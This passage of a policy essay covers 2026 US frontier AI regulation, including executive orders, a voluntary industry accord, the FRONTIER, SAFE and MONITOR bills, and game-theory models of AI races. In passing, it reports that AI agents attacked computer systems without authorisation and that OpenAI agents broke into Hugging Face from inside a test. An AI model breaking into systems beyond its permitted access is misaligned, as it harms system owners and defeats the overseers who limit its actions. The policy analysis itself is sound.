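There are good reasons to keep some of the testing secret, since published test questions would show foreign intelligence services what American agencies look for, and developers could train their models to pass. De Mooy accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle, but she objects to hiding the threshold as well as the tests. For decades the government has published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds at which export controls apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. As the Atlantic Council puts it, "a standard no one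 can see is one no company can plan around." A public threshold would be rough, because hacking ability is harder to quantify than key length, but most developers would still know whether they needed to prepare for a review.

People who want more regulation and people who want less have both criticised the order. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects that it relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which agencies must publish their proposals and answer comments. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks the order sets up the framework for a workable system but doesn't make it mandatory. These objections are compatible, since a statute could bind both developers and officials. According to thezvi, while the order still appeared to have been abandoned, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the AI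 forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that its particular system was probably worse than nothing.

Early access to a frontier model lets a bank find security flaws in its software before criminals do, and lets a technology company build products before its competitors. When officials help choose who gets early access and publish no criteria, an excluded company cannot tell whether it failed a security check or lacked connections in the White House.

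### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The fear that officials will use security powers against companies they dislike comes largely from the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The company refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Atlantic Council notes that this label is usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and that litigation over it was continuing in July.

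The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in suppliers that will not withdraw a tool during an operation, but it could have protected that interest by buying from someone else. Calling an American developer a security risk during a dispute over contract terms warns other developers that they may be punished for refusing the government's demands. The label is also hard to reconcile with the aim of beating China, since Anthropic is one of the companies responsible for the American lead. The Commerce Department had an agreement to test the same company's models before release, so the government was treating Anthropic as both a partner and a threat.

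The Fable 5 order seems more likely to have come from a security scare than from the same quarrel. The complaint came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. A different department issued the order and lifted it in less than three weeks, and OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, also had to restrict a new model that summer. Still, the timing, the lack of an explanation, and Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same things are reasons for suspicion. The designation is a better example of the danger because the dispute came before the security label.

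The Atlantic Council proposes several safeguards for emergency orders against a widely used model. The government would first have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. CAISI would do the safety reviews, and the export-control bureau could impose restrictions only if CAISI had made a written finding. CAISI is short of money and has no confirmed director, so it would need to grow first. The Atlantic Council also acknowledges that companies may stop sharing information with officials who can punish them for what they disclose.

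### The accord and the SI Force

After AI agents attacked computer systems without authorisation that summer, the administration added a second voluntary arrangement that covered more than cyber abilities. On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord left open the possibility of future regulation but relied mostly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump calls this "self-policing". In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the SI Force.

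On 3 December the task force met the signatories and set the first dates, which CNA (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
- By the same day, the companies are to announce how they will introduce internal controls, including controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
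- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place.
- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

These commitments are more specific than anything the administration had asked of developers before, and they cover how models behave inside the companies. But each company hires its own auditor, and nobody can fine a company that misses a deadline. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, and other organisations wrote to the Senate that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

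Trump's officials could correctly reply that the accord produced deadlines within ten weeks, while Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law. The accord may also be useful as a trial of methods that a statute could later require.

### From the June draft to the midterms

Congress began with the Great American AI Act, which Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released in draft in June 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a framework on catastrophic risks and cybersecurity, issue a safety report before deploying each new frontier model, and report accidents to CAISI. In exchange, the federal rules would have preempted state rules for three years. The preemption was narrower than in earlier proposals because, according to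 the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft left states largely free to regulate how people deploy AI and sell it to consumers. Even so, the conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter".

Obernolte, who had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption, worked with Trahan to turn part of the nearly 300-page draft into the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on 23 July with the Florida Republican Scott Franklin and others. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte saying that the act would keep the United States the global leader in AI. The bill would require every frontier developer to report on its new models and disclose critical safety incidents. The largest developers would also have to satisfy a licensed private body,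 called an independent verification organisation, that their safety practices were adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out an unusual provision that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Senate was moving in a similar direction. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

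Anthropic's draft bill drew criticism after Politico published a leaked copy in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite it. Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, included government authority to block unsafe models. It also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

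Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. The new Congress meets in January.

### Three bills compared

Three proposals for frontier models were before Congress by early December. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not joined the new version. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act after a November outline. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) is the main source for the comparison below and gives a start date only for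 SAFE.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside companies | Independent verification organisations |
| **Power to block a model** | Government may block dangerous models | Commerce Secretary may block a release or order an emergency halt | No release of an advanced model without approval |
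| **State laws** | Displaces weaker laws, keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger laws | Keeps stronger laws |
| **Start date** | Not given | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Not given |

All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would create a full licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues regard as a formal version of what the administration already does. If they are right, licensing might help developers, who would at least know that they needed approval and who had to give it. A licensing law could face a constitutional challenge if it covers the publication of a model's trained parameters, or weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends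 that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

SAFE reaches furthest into development. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. The argument for speed applies most directly to SAFE, because the bill would slow research as well as releases and would not apply to Chinese companies. Whether the slowdown would be serious depends on where CAISI set the limits, which the bill leaves open.

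SAFE might also start too late. If Trump signed it in March 2027, most of its requirements would take effect in September 2028. That delay is unlikely to satisfy supporters who believe AI research is about to be automated, and Hashim and colleagues call it the bill's biggest problem.

None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which departs sharply from the June draft of the FRONTIER Act. As Obernolte and Trahan first introduced it, that bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision replaces this with floor preemption, which lets states set stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Maloy, the Republican sponsor of SAFE, also wants states to keep their powers, and says that her bill "leaves room for Utah and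 other states to set safeguards of their own" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. This is worse for the industry than the June draft, because developers would take on federal duties and still face different rules in different states.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Democrat Ted Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, might move first. It would require the largest developers to remain able to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Lieu wants the bill passed before the new Congress arrives. However, it covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that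 the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face began inside a test and ran on an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered that break-in, even though the break-in made it urgent.

### The votes

These bills need more than a simple majority to become law. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains that most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even with every Democrat in favor, a bill would need four Republican senators to reach Trump, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to become law over his veto. Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably attainable for an AI bill but an override would be pretty hard.

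He expects more success with measures that already have supporters in both parties, such as protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress and requiring developers to secure their models against Chinese theft. Congress could attach some of them to must-pass bills. Trump would find it difficult to oppose the security requirement on his own terms, because its purpose is to keep American technology from China.

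Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligence permanently, which goes far beyond all three bills. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. Owen Daniels of CSET suggested to AP that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March framework, though he doubted they could do so and still satisfy their voters. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

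## Formal models of a race between rivals

Whether a domestic safety rule helps or hurts depends partly on how foreign rivals respond, and game theory is one way to analyse this. A modeller gives each player some choices, assigns a value to every outcome, and looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player could do better by changing only their own. Because the results follow from the assumptions, a model can show that a policy argument is logically consistent or that it depends on an unstated premise. It cannot show how likely an AI disaster is, so the probabilities below are only illustrative.

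### Two teams and one safety choice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is that team's safety level.

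A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − D. Winning this way is worth about s − D to the follower, because that is its chance of a safe success. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore undercuts the leader when

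s − D > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can afford a safety level of D/e, or total safety if D/e is above 1, and it has no reason to choose less. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can set s at 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%. If the lead doubles to 0.4, the leader can raise s to 0.8, and the probability falls to 20%. This supports Amodei's claim that a secure American lead makes caution possible. But better relations with the rival can substitute for a longer lead. Halving enmity to 0.25 while the lead stays at 0.2 also lowers the probability to 20%, because it depends only on the ratio of D to e.

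### Adding a safety rule

The following calculations extend the model and do not appear in the paper. They show what happens when a government sets a minimum safety level or adds a burden, with the lead kept at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5.

| Rule | Winner | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster | Value to leader | Value to follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
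| Minimum of 0.6 for the leader only | Follower | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Minimum of 0.6 for both | Leader | 0.8 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Paperwork that costs the leader 0.1 of its lead | Leader | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

When the minimum applies only to the leader, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.4. The leading country loses the race and the world is no safer, which is what Trump and Sacks fear. With a slightly weaker minimum of 0.5, the follower wins at 0.3 and the probability of disaster rises to 70%. A stricter minimum of 0.8 reduces it to 40%, because the follower can win with more safety, but the leader still loses. A minimum of 0.4 or less has no effect, since the leader would have been that careful anyway.

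When the minimum applies to both teams, the follower cannot go below 0.6, so the leader wins with safety just under 0.8. Both teams are better off than without a rule, even though the follower is certain to lose. The follower also does as well as it would if the rule bound only the leader. This result strongly supports the case against deregulation, but it requires a rule that binds the foreign rival too, and the model assumes the rule is enforced.

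The case for deregulation is stronger for rules that only add paperwork. A rule that slows the leader without making its AI safer shrinks the lead, so the leader can take fewer precautions without falling behind. A badly designed safety rule can therefore make a disaster more likely even if the leader still wins.

All these cases treat the United States as a single team, although its companies also compete with each other. Suppose the leader's closest rival is another American company, 0.1 behind, while the best Chinese team is 0.4 behind. If enmity between all of them is 0.5, the domestic rival limits the leader's safety to 0.2. The probability of disaster is then 80%, and a longer lead over China would not change it.

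If Congress sets a minimum safety level of 0.6 for American companies only, the second company cannot go below it, so the leader wins at just under 0.7. The Chinese team could overtake only by cutting its safety to 0.3, but it prefers to lose, because losing to a fairly safe winner is worth 0.35 to it. The probability of disaster falls from 80% to 30%, and China does not win. The Chinese team would undercut the leader only if the minimum rose above 0.8, which is the team's distance behind the leader divided by enmity.

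A purely domestic rule can therefore work if the main pressure on the leader comes from other domestic companies and the foreign rival is far enough behind. Sacks's figure of six to nine months is not enough to determine whether China is that far behind, because the answer also depends on how many months a given precaution delays a company and on the gap between American companies.

### More teams and better information

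Armstrong and colleagues also consider races with more than two teams and with different amounts of information. They draw each team's capability at random from a range. When the range is wide, skill matters more than risk-taking. The table gives results from their formulas when enmity is at its maximum and the range is twice as wide as the safety scale.

| What each team knows | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with five teams |
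|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

A more surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about where they stand, because a team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut its precautions. If this were generally true, publishing precise estimates of the American lead could be dangerous.

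Armstrong and colleagues assume that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a small advantage only improves a team's chances. They call a race "decisive" when small advantages matter a lot, and they found that public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In other races it is safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the extra risk from teams that discover they are close. They also mention that a state may invest too much in capability if it overestimates its rival. Officials who exaggerate China's progress to win support for deregulation could lead their own state to make this mistake.

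A 2022 draft of the same research, Emery, Park and Trager's *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, drops another of Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The race generally becomes more dangerous as more of the risk comes from the losers, because losers tend to be weaker teams that have taken fewer precautions and because each player is tempted to rely on the precautions of others. A disaster caused by a loser resembles the feared Chinese accident that spreads abroad.

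*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and making it safe. AGI usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms speeds up development and raises the chance that AGI is disastrous when it arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they all race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances. Deregulation that attracts new frontier developers might therefore speed up the country's AI development and make it less safe, though start-ups that only build products on existing models would not have this effect.

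### A laggard with little to lose

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, show that a longer lead does not always make a race safer when the players can wait and learn, whereas it always does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In their model, two states compete for a decisive strategic advantage, and their technical knowledge grows by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

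A state that is hopelessly behind has little reason to gamble, so the overall risk is often lowest then. The danger comes from a state that is behind but still has a decent chance of winning with a technology it barely understands, because it will gamble if enmity is high. The leader may then take more risks too, to win before its rival causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so a close race can be safer than an unequal one. If enmity is moderate, however, the laggard waits until it has caught up to gamble, which makes a close race more dangerous.

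Chip export controls could therefore make Chinese developers more careful or less careful, depending on how far behind the controls leave them and how badly Beijing wants to win. The model gives a reason to doubt that a longer lead is an unqualified benefit, which is how American companies often treat it. It does not follow that Washington should help China catch up. Stafford and colleagues warn against such a conclusion and suggest that reducing enmity may be a better option, since higher enmity never reduces the risk of disaster in their model.

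They also found that safety research can backfire, because making the technology slightly safer can lead states to use it when they would otherwise have held back. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster from each deployment is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits, and above 20% there is one in which both wait. When enmity is high, states may be willing to deploy the technology anyway, and then the same research makes them safer.

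The two states might instead make a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement because each side would lose something by breaking it. When the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. This bargain would be difficult for the United States today, since most of its policy is meant to stop China from acquiring American discoveries.

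### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think a joint slowdown is impossible often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A promise to cooperate would not hold without enforcement, because each side would break it even if certain that the other would keep it.

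In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter should cooperate if he expects the other to, and otherwise go after the rabbit. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both equilibria, so the players need assurance that the other will cooperate more than they need a punishment for defecting.

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out which game describes a race to build artificial superintelligence. If neither side builds it, both get zero. If only one side builds it, either that side keeps control of it and wins, or everyone suffers a disaster. If both build it, each has an equal chance of finishing first. The table gives the value to one player when a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a disaster −9.

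| Own choice and rival's choice | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Build while the rival pauses | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Pause while the rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If the probability of disaster is 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, each side does better by matching its rival's choice to build or pause, so the game is a stag hunt. The threshold between the two games is 10%. In general, if a disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + k), which is 1% when k is 99 and 50% when k is 1.

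The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, so fear of a Chinese victory cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the more a player fears losing, the more it must trust its rival to pause, which the post leaves out. With the values above and a 20% risk of disaster, a player should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If losing is three times as bad, that minimum rises to about 62%. If the risk of disaster is 11%, barely above the threshold, the minimum is 90% even with the original values. So even if an agreement is possible, it could easily fail if each government is only slightly worried about disaster and very worried about losing.

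The two governments also have to believe they are in the same game. Trump says that critics of AI describe things that will never happen, and someone who believes this faces a prisoner's dilemma however great the real danger is. If Beijing knows he believes it, it has a reason to build as well. A commenter on the post adds that a leader might value winning far more than the example assumes, because superintelligence could let him live almost forever. Valuing winning more would raise the threshold.

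Companies can also overlook a shared interest in safety when the harm from unsafe development is delayed. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated race in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. A company earns 2.4 for unsafe work against a safe rival and 2.0 if both are unsafe, but only 1.0 if both are safe. Unsafe development therefore looks better in every round, even for the two companies together, but it carries a growing risk of a setback at the end. A company that judged each release separately would see safety rules only as a loss until it was too late.

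Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield wrote about the same incentives without a full mathematical model in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust each other, gain a lot if both cooperate and lose a lot if neither does. It also helps if a company loses little when its rival breaks a promise, and if the rival gains little by breaking it. Governments and companies can change several of these factors, for example by working together on safety research or opening their development to outside checks. The paper is about companies, which share courts and regulators in a way that the United States and China do not.

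Many supporters of speed remain unconvinced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful." In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that the United States and China are accelerating their AI investment although both acknowledge that it could end in catastrophe. Standard investment theory predicts that a player facing so much uncertainty would wait. Tan explains the acceleration as a race in which each side invests early to keep the other from winning everything. He expects that smaller disasters would not stop the race, because the prize would still go to a single winner. If he is right, the "AI Chernobyl" that Harris imagines might not lead Trump and Xi to negotiate.

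### Slowing down without a treaty

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if all his competitors would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, who report this exchange, have written two papers on whether selfish rivals could slow down without one. Their models are of profit-seeking firms, but the economists think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

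*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' maximum speed. If the better of their two AI systems gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. "Pacing" means developing no faster than safety knowledge advances.

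The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. If the effective disaster rate from racing is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing permanently. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advances at 90% of the maximum speed, the two cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

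The middle range is like a stag hunt, where a firm's best choice depends on what its rival will do. In one example, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 by racing immediately and 0.3396 by slowing down until its rival catches up, if both then race. Slowing down is slightly worse in that case, but it would be better if the rival were going to pace after catching up.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm can keep a new model secret for six months and safety advances at half the maximum speed. If the firm raced for those six months while its rival kept pace with safety, it would be three months of full-speed work ahead before the rival noticed. At middling levels of risk, pacing lasts only if rivals can detect racing soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could speed up detection, so they would be useful even if they never found a fault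 in a model. For companies in another country, the question is whether outsiders could verify their progress.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a starker choice, in which each firm decides when to stop for good. If both firms see each other's decisions immediately and know each other to be rational, they stop by a predictable point. But if each suspects that its rival might be a fanatic who will never stop, the outcome depends on how much they trust each other to be rational. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in certain disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever.

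More transparency does not always help here. A firm that will quickly find out whether its rival has stopped can more safely wait and stop second. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, though very fast detection restores it.

This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because the two models concern different information. Learning that a rival is equally capable gives a team a reason to hurry, while learning that the rival has slowed down gives it a reason to do the same. A government that wants restraint would benefit more from evidence about what its rival is doing than from a ranking of AI models.

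### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman dispute the view that the United States must build superintelligence first because it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If it would, they argue, China has a strong reason to stop the United States by force before it succeeds. A system capable of defeating a great power would also be very dangerous if its developers lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to keep control. Even a controlled system could let a small group in Washington or in a company overpower American democratic institutions. They conclude that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt, and that cooperation is in the American interest.

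Other writers support the claim about lost time. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's simple picture, in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range that safety research has made manageable. A developer has to hold back when capabilities are about to leave that range, and competition makes this harder. Racing also shortens the time researchers have to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Officials who consider second place unacceptable might come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

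The argument works against anyone who says both that AI will decide who rules the world and that its dangers are exaggerated. It is weaker against sceptics such as Huang, or against someone who wants the United States to sell more software than China, since they can reject the premise about superintelligence. But they then lose the most urgent reason for racing, because an ordinary commercial lead is not worth a large risk of catastrophe.

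A better reply from supporters of speed is that a system's power and the difficulty of controlling it are separate matters. Someone can consistently believe that superintelligence would be decisive and that American engineers would probably control it. In the LessWrong example, this person puts the risk of disaster below the threshold and remains in a prisoner's dilemma. The Manhattan Trap therefore needs evidence that control is difficult, which game theory cannot provide. Incidents such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face are more relevant to this point than any of the models.

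Showing that cooperation would be better does not show that it can happen. In a stag hunt, a government that expects its rival to race should race as well. Katzke and Futerman give Washington a reason to seek an agreement, but not to slow down alone if none can be reached.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a harsher way to prevent a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state to sabotage any rival that tries to gain total dominance through AI. The state might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of new models, and in the extreme case bomb data centres. If both sides know this, neither should start such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the relationship between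 the major AI powers.

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects has an advantage over a treaty, because it doesn't require the two governments to trust each other's promises. Advanced AI also depends on large data centres, which are difficult to hide and easy to damage. If the threat is credible, an American sprint for dominance would be pointless, because China would sabotage it before it succeeded. The argument for speed would then be much weaker, even without considering the risk of an accident.

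But deterrence works only if each side can recognise the act it has promised to punish. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI capabilities improve gradually, and an ordinary commercial training run might look much like a bid for dominance. Some important advances may be better methods that outsiders cannot detect. It is therefore hard for a state to decide what should trigger an attack, since an early threshold would require constant attacks and a late one might leave it unable to stop its rival.

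Sabotage also has to come before the rival succeeds, whereas a state relying on nuclear deterrence can wait and still retaliate after an attack. A government that thinks its opponent is close may therefore feel it must strike immediately, even on poor evidence. The target might then respond with conventional or nuclear weapons, and a government that expects this may not carry out its threat of sabotage.

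*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives some support to these worries. In its simplest game, a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries sabotage each other. Hendrycks and colleagues hope instead that the threat of sabotage will make sabotage itself unnecessary. Which view is closer to the truth depends on whether each government believes the other will leave it alone if it holds back. Root also adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike to the game, and each addition makes the competition less stable. In a further version, the accumulated risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI to others could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

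The domestic measures with the widest support would also make sabotage harder. Members of both parties want American developers to secure their models against Chinese theft, and some of the same defences would protect a training run from Chinese interference. Better security would preserve the American lead but weaken one of the threats that are supposed to keep the race from escalating.

### Does safety always cost speed?

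Most of these models build in a conflict between safety and speed. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, money spent on safety can't be spent on speed. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the most advantageous design may sometimes also be the safest in some respects, but they think real conflicts are common enough to deserve study.

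If each unit of safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model reduced speed by only half a unit, a leader with the original lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 would choose safety of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the probability of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. Doubling the lead would have the same effect. If safety didn't reduce speed at all, every team would choose total safety and there would be no race to the bottom. Money spent on safety methods that slow development less could therefore reduce the risk as much as money spent on staying ahead of China, although Stafford and colleagues' finding about small safety improvements is a reason for caution.

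Some safety work does make AI more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained with human feedback to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. OpenAI had developed this training partly to align models, and it became a standard way to make commercial chatbots. Customers also want models that follow instructions and don't leak confidential information, which is part of Sacks's case for leaving safety to the market.

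Weak safeguards can also lose a developer time. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales when Claude Fable 5 was suspended, and it might have lost less by spending an extra week on the model's safeguards.

Other precautions do slow a developer down. Holding back a finished model for testing takes time, and limiting automated research would remove one of the fastest ways to build the next model. A company has little reason to adopt such measures on its own if the harm would fall mostly on other people. Formal race models are most useful for analyzing these precautions. These are also the precautions a law would have to require, because companies already have commercial reasons to adopt the rest.

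## Earlier races in which rivalry was set against caution

Formal models usually treat each side's lead or chance of disaster as known, but governments in real races had to guess at both. In the five cases below, people in government used a rival's progress as a reason to hurry or to relax rules. Three concern weapons, and the other two concern airliners and financial regulation.

### The German atomic bomb

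In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the American atomic project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were due. He had no access to intelligence about Germany and assumed that German physicists knew as much as his own colleagues. This assumption helped his case for a bigger and faster American programme.

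That same month Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments chief and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, according to Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). The Germans also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed, while the Americans overestimated the Germans.

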